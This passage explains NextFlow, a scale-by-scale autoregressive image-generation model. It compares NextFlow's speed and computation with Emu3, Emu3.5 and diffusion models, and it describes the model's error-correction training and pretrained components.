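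Zhang and colleagues report that this takes 5 seconds and a sixth of the computation of a comparable diffusion model. They say that generating a picture of this size one token at a time can take over 10 minutes, citing Emu3 and Emu3.5. That is plausible for Emu3 on ordinary software, since it would need 16,384 tokens. BAAI reports shorter times for Emu3.5, about eight and a half minutes, or two minutes on FlagScale.

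*UniGen-AR* (2026) reports that another model that predicts by scale uses less than a tenth of the computation of its diffusion counterpart, an even larger reduction. These models seem to keep most of the efficiency of next-token prediction without its slow generation.

The model predicts a whole grid at once, drawing each token independently, so neighboring patches can be inconsistent, and a mistake in a coarse grid can spread to the finer ones. Zhang and colleagues reduce these errors by including some slightly wrong tokens in training, so that the model learns to correct them. They also offer an optional diffusion decoder that improves details such as small faces and text, though their reported scores don't use it.

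NextFlow supports the broader claim that one transformer can produce text and good pictures from discrete tokens. It is also evidence against Emu3's method of generating pictures patch by patch, which Zhang and colleagues abandoned as too slow. Like Emu3.5, NextFlow relies on pretrained parts. Its transformer started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its tokenizer includes an encoder from SigLIP 2.
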